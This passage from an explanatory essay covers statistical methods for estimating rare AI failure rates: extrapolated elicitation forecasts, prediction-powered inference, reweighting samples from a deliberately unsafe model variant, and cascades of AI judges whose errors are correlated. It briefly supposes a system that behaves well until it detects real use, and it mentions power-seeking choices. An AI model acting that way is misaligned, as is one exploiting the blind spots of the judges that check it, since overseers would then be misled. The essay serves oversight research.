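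Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, or of a keyword within it, which software can read directly from the model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) criticises such hand-crafted stand-ins for harm. In a more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the keyword. The average error for the riskiest prompt was only 0.17, or a factor of 1.5, but these forecasts extended only to 10,000 prompts. The test involved at least a million answers, too many for people to read, so the method is practical only for behaviour that software can recognise.

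The researchers also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose power-seeking and similar options in multiple-choice questions under different standing instructions. The forecast for the worst instruction was off by 0.05 in probability on average, but by 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no instruction in the test had made the bad option the more likely choice.

This method extracts far more information from a test with no failures than the rule of three does, but it needs stronger assumptions. The rule requires only random, independent checks, while the forecast also requires the line to stay straight beyond the data. The line rests on only ten scores, so one unusual prompt can tilt it. The experiments extrapolated by at most a factor of about 1,000, whereas a popular chatbot answers billions of prompts a day. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale but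 could not test this. They also assume that the test prompts come from the same source as those in real use, but people trying to misuse a model may change their prompts when the old ones fail.

### Correcting a cheap score with a random audit

An engineer often has a cheap score for every run and a human verdict for only a few. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in a paper of that name, combines the two to estimate an average such as the failure rate. It takes the average score over all runs and subtracts the average gap between score and verdict on a random checked subset:

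estimate = average score on all runs − average of (score − human verdict) on the checked runs.

Suppose an automatic judge marks 4.0 per cent of 100,000 runs as failures. People check a random sample of 1,000 runs and find 50 failures, or 5.0 per cent. The judge caught 35 of these and wrongly marked three other runs as failures, so it marked 38 runs in the sample, or 3.8 per cent. That is 1.2 points too low. Adding 1.2 points to the judge's 4.0 per cent for all the runs gives a corrected estimate of 5.2 per cent.

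The 95 per cent interval around the estimate extends on each side by

1.96 × √(variance of the gap / n + variance of the score / N),

where n is the number of checked runs and N the number of all runs. With these figures it is 5.2 ± 0.8 per cent. The human checks alone would give 5.0 ± 1.4, and narrowing that to ± 0.8 would take about 2,600 human checks instead of 1,000. The gain comes from the gap varying less than the verdicts do, since the judge and the people disagreed on only 18 runs. (Survey statisticians have long used the same formula, under the name of the difference estimator.)

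If the judge is poor, the gap can vary more than the verdicts, and the correction then adds noise. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a tuning factor that gives a poor judge less weight. When the factor is zero, the method uses only the human checks.

The checked subset has to be random because the formula assumes that the judge errs as often on the unchecked runs as on the checked ones. Suppose the engineers instead use their 1,000 checks on runs that the judge marked as failures. About 8 per cent of those marks are false alarms, so the average gap is +8 points and the "corrected" failure rate is 4 − 8 = −4 per cent. Somebody would notice this mistake because a failure rate can't be negative. A mistake that is harder to notice is to check only short, simple runs on which the judge is nearly always right. The gap would then be close to zero, and the engineers would report a failure rate of 4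 per cent with unjustified confidence.

Even a random subset doesn't help much with rare failures that the judge misses. Suppose the people and the judge agree on all 1,000 checked runs. The measured gap never varies, so the formula gives an interval of only ± 0.1 points. But by the rule of three, the judge could still miss failures in up to 300 of the 100,000 runs (0.3 per cent). Angelopoulos and colleagues also give versions of the method that don't depend on large-sample approximations, and these versions would be safer here.

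### Checking the runs that look unusual

A team that wants to find failures as well as count them will look first at runs that seem odd. Suppose software flags 10,000 of a million runs as unusual. The team checks 200 flagged runs and finds 40 failures, then checks 200 of the others at random and finds none. If it had spread the 400 checks over all the runs, it would have found about one such failure, and quite possibly none.

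The raw figure of 40 failures in 400 checks, or 10 per cent, overstates the failure rate because the team checked flagged runs far more often than the rest. It checked one in 50 of the flagged runs, so the 40 failures there represent about 2,000, or 0.2 per cent of the million runs. Among the rest, each checked run represents 4,950. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.5 per cent for these runs, so they could contain almost 15,000 failures. The targeted checks found nearly all the examples that engineers could learn from, but most of the uncertainty about the overall rate comes from the runs that looked normal.

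Reweighting can also make rare failures cheaper to measure. Angell and colleagues estimate how often a language model gives a harmful answer to one particular prompt. They make an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activity, and sample answers from that version. Each harmful answer then counts in proportion to

probability under the real model / probability under the unsafe version.

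Suppose the real model gives harmful answers with probability 0.0001 and the unsafe model with probability 0.2, and that each harmful answer is 2,000 times less likely under the real model. Among 500 answers from the unsafe model, about 100 are harmful, and each counts as 1/2,000, or 0.0005, of an answer. They add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the correct rate. A sample of 500 answers from the real model would have only a 5 per cent chance of including even one harmful answer.

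In their experiments, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. They also showed that checking only one answer per request can miss many failures. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each of 313 harmful requests once, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of them, but when it answered each 10,000 times, 74 per cent got at least one harmful answer. The method's estimate will usually be too low if the unsafe version seldom produces some kind of harmful answer that the real model can give.

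Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use a different method, which estimates the rate of a rare failure in stages. Suppose one prompt in ten makes a model's response exceed a certain length. The software generates more prompts like those, finds the length that one in ten of the new responses exceeds, and repeats. If, after three such stages, a fifth of the latest prompts produce responses long enough to count as failures, the failure rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or one in 5,000. Some of their estimates needed only 200 evaluations. But the prompts came from an artificial distribution they built from another model's vocabulary, and they caution that the results are not failure rates in real use.

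OpenAI's deployment simulation has the opposite weakness. It estimates how often a behaviour occurs in conversations resembling real use, but Eshra and colleagues note that the estimates lose precision when the behaviour is rare enough.

### AI judges in place of people

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that a limited amount of expensive oversight will probably be enough to stop an AI system from causing harm in the average case. It may not prevent rare failures, particularly in situations unlike those in training. For example, 1,000 human checks are enough to estimate a failure rate of 5 per cent, but they will almost certainly miss a failure that happens once in a million runs.

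Their remedy is to hand much of the checking to cheaper AI judges, which can check far more cases than people can. A judge should pass a case to a better judge or a person when its confidence is low. They also suggest arranging judges in a series, with a cheap filter first and more precise judges after it.

Suppose 100 of a million runs are harmful. A fast filter catches 95 of them and also flags 2 per cent of the harmless runs, or about 20,000. A slower judge examines everything flagged and keeps 90 of the 95 harmful runs and 1 per cent of the harmless ones, about 200. People then review roughly 290 runs and find 90 of the 100 harmful ones. If they had picked 290 runs at random, they would have had a 3 per cent chance of finding any harmful runs.

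This only works if the judges catch 95 per cent of harmful runs. Shah and colleagues accept that cheap judges will be less accurate than expensive oversight and typically weaker than the systems they check. They propose testing a judge on artificial failures, made by slightly altering real runs. This is a sensible test, but it only measures how well the judge catches the kinds of failure that people thought to create.

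A more serious objection is that a judge may make the same mistakes as the system it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that language models used as judges overstate the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same provider, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that judges give higher scores to models that make similar mistakes to their own, and that these mistakes are becoming more alike as models become more capable.

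Using several judges helps less than it seems to. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten judges built on open models choose the better of two answers, and compared their choices with trusted labels. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21. The number of independent judges that would give as precise an average is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation),

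which comes to about 3.5 for these ten.

The problem was worse among stronger judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. If two judges are each wrong 8 per cent of the time, both will be wrong in 0.6 per cent of cases when their errors are independent, but in 4.8 per cent when the correlation is 0.56. At that correlation, a second judge would catch only about 40 per cent of the first one's errors, even though the two judges come from different companies.

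Weaker judges from another family can add more independent evidence. The errors of frontier and open judges had a correlation of only 0.07, and adding five open judges to six frontier ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But a majority vote of the three strongest judges was slightly more accurate than a vote of all eleven (93.3 per cent against 91.5 per cent).

Some of the apparent errors may be disagreements about what counts as correct. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of AI judge tended to be wrong in the same places. It could not determine how much of this overlap came from shared training, literal reading of the marking rules, or conventions that the human raters followed but never wrote down.

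AI judges are still useful because human checks on a random subset can correct for their errors on average. The correction works just as well when the judges share an error, since it compares them with people rather than with one another. Hossain and colleagues also recommend a small trusted set for measuring judges' accuracy and finding the mistakes they share. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) corrects the results using the judge's rates of true and false alarms, and can do this separately for different kinds of output. Separate corrections help when a judge is accurate overall but poor on one kind of failure, as with the robot arm and the wrong drawer. For rare failures, though, the rule of three again limits what the trusted set can establish.

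### Situations that never enter the sample

Suppose engineers check 300 random daytime trips by a robotaxi and find no failures, but 5 per cent of its trips are at night. The upper bound of 1 per cent on the failure rate applies only to daytime trips. For all trips together, the bound is 0.95 × 1 + 5, or about 6 per cent, because every night trip could fail. Checking another 10,000 daytime trips would not bring it below 5 per cent.

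None of the methods above can fill this gap. Reweighting can make a rarely chosen trip count for more, but it gives no weight to a trip that had no chance of selection. The forecast of Jones and colleagues extrapolates a trend from the kinds of prompt in the test, and a new kind may follow a different trend. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend their method to handle certain differences between the checked and unchecked runs, but a person still has to check some relevant cases. An AI judge can examine the night trips, but unless people check some of them too, nobody knows how far to trust its judgments there.

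A software update creates the same gap, since an audit of the old version may not apply to the new one. A clean check of Waymo's cars in July 2025 would not have revealed the fault introduced in the August release. Shah and colleagues also consider a system that behaves well until it has good evidence that it is in real use. No sample of test runs, however large or random, could reveal that such a system would later misbehave.

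Other failures can go uncounted even when they are in the sample. People will record a failed run as a success if the camera hides the fault, as with the robot hand's false grasp, or if nobody has told them to look for it. A forecast has the same limit because it covers only behaviour someone has defined in advance.

Engineers can at least compare the situations they have checked with those in which the system acts. For the robotaxi, they could count trips by time of day, weather and nearby vehicles, then set aside some human checks for each rare combination. They can also keep checking random runs after release. These checks would include night driving as soon as the cars did any, although by then a failure could injure someone. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during real use, so that the forecast accounts for new kinds of prompts as people start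 sending them.
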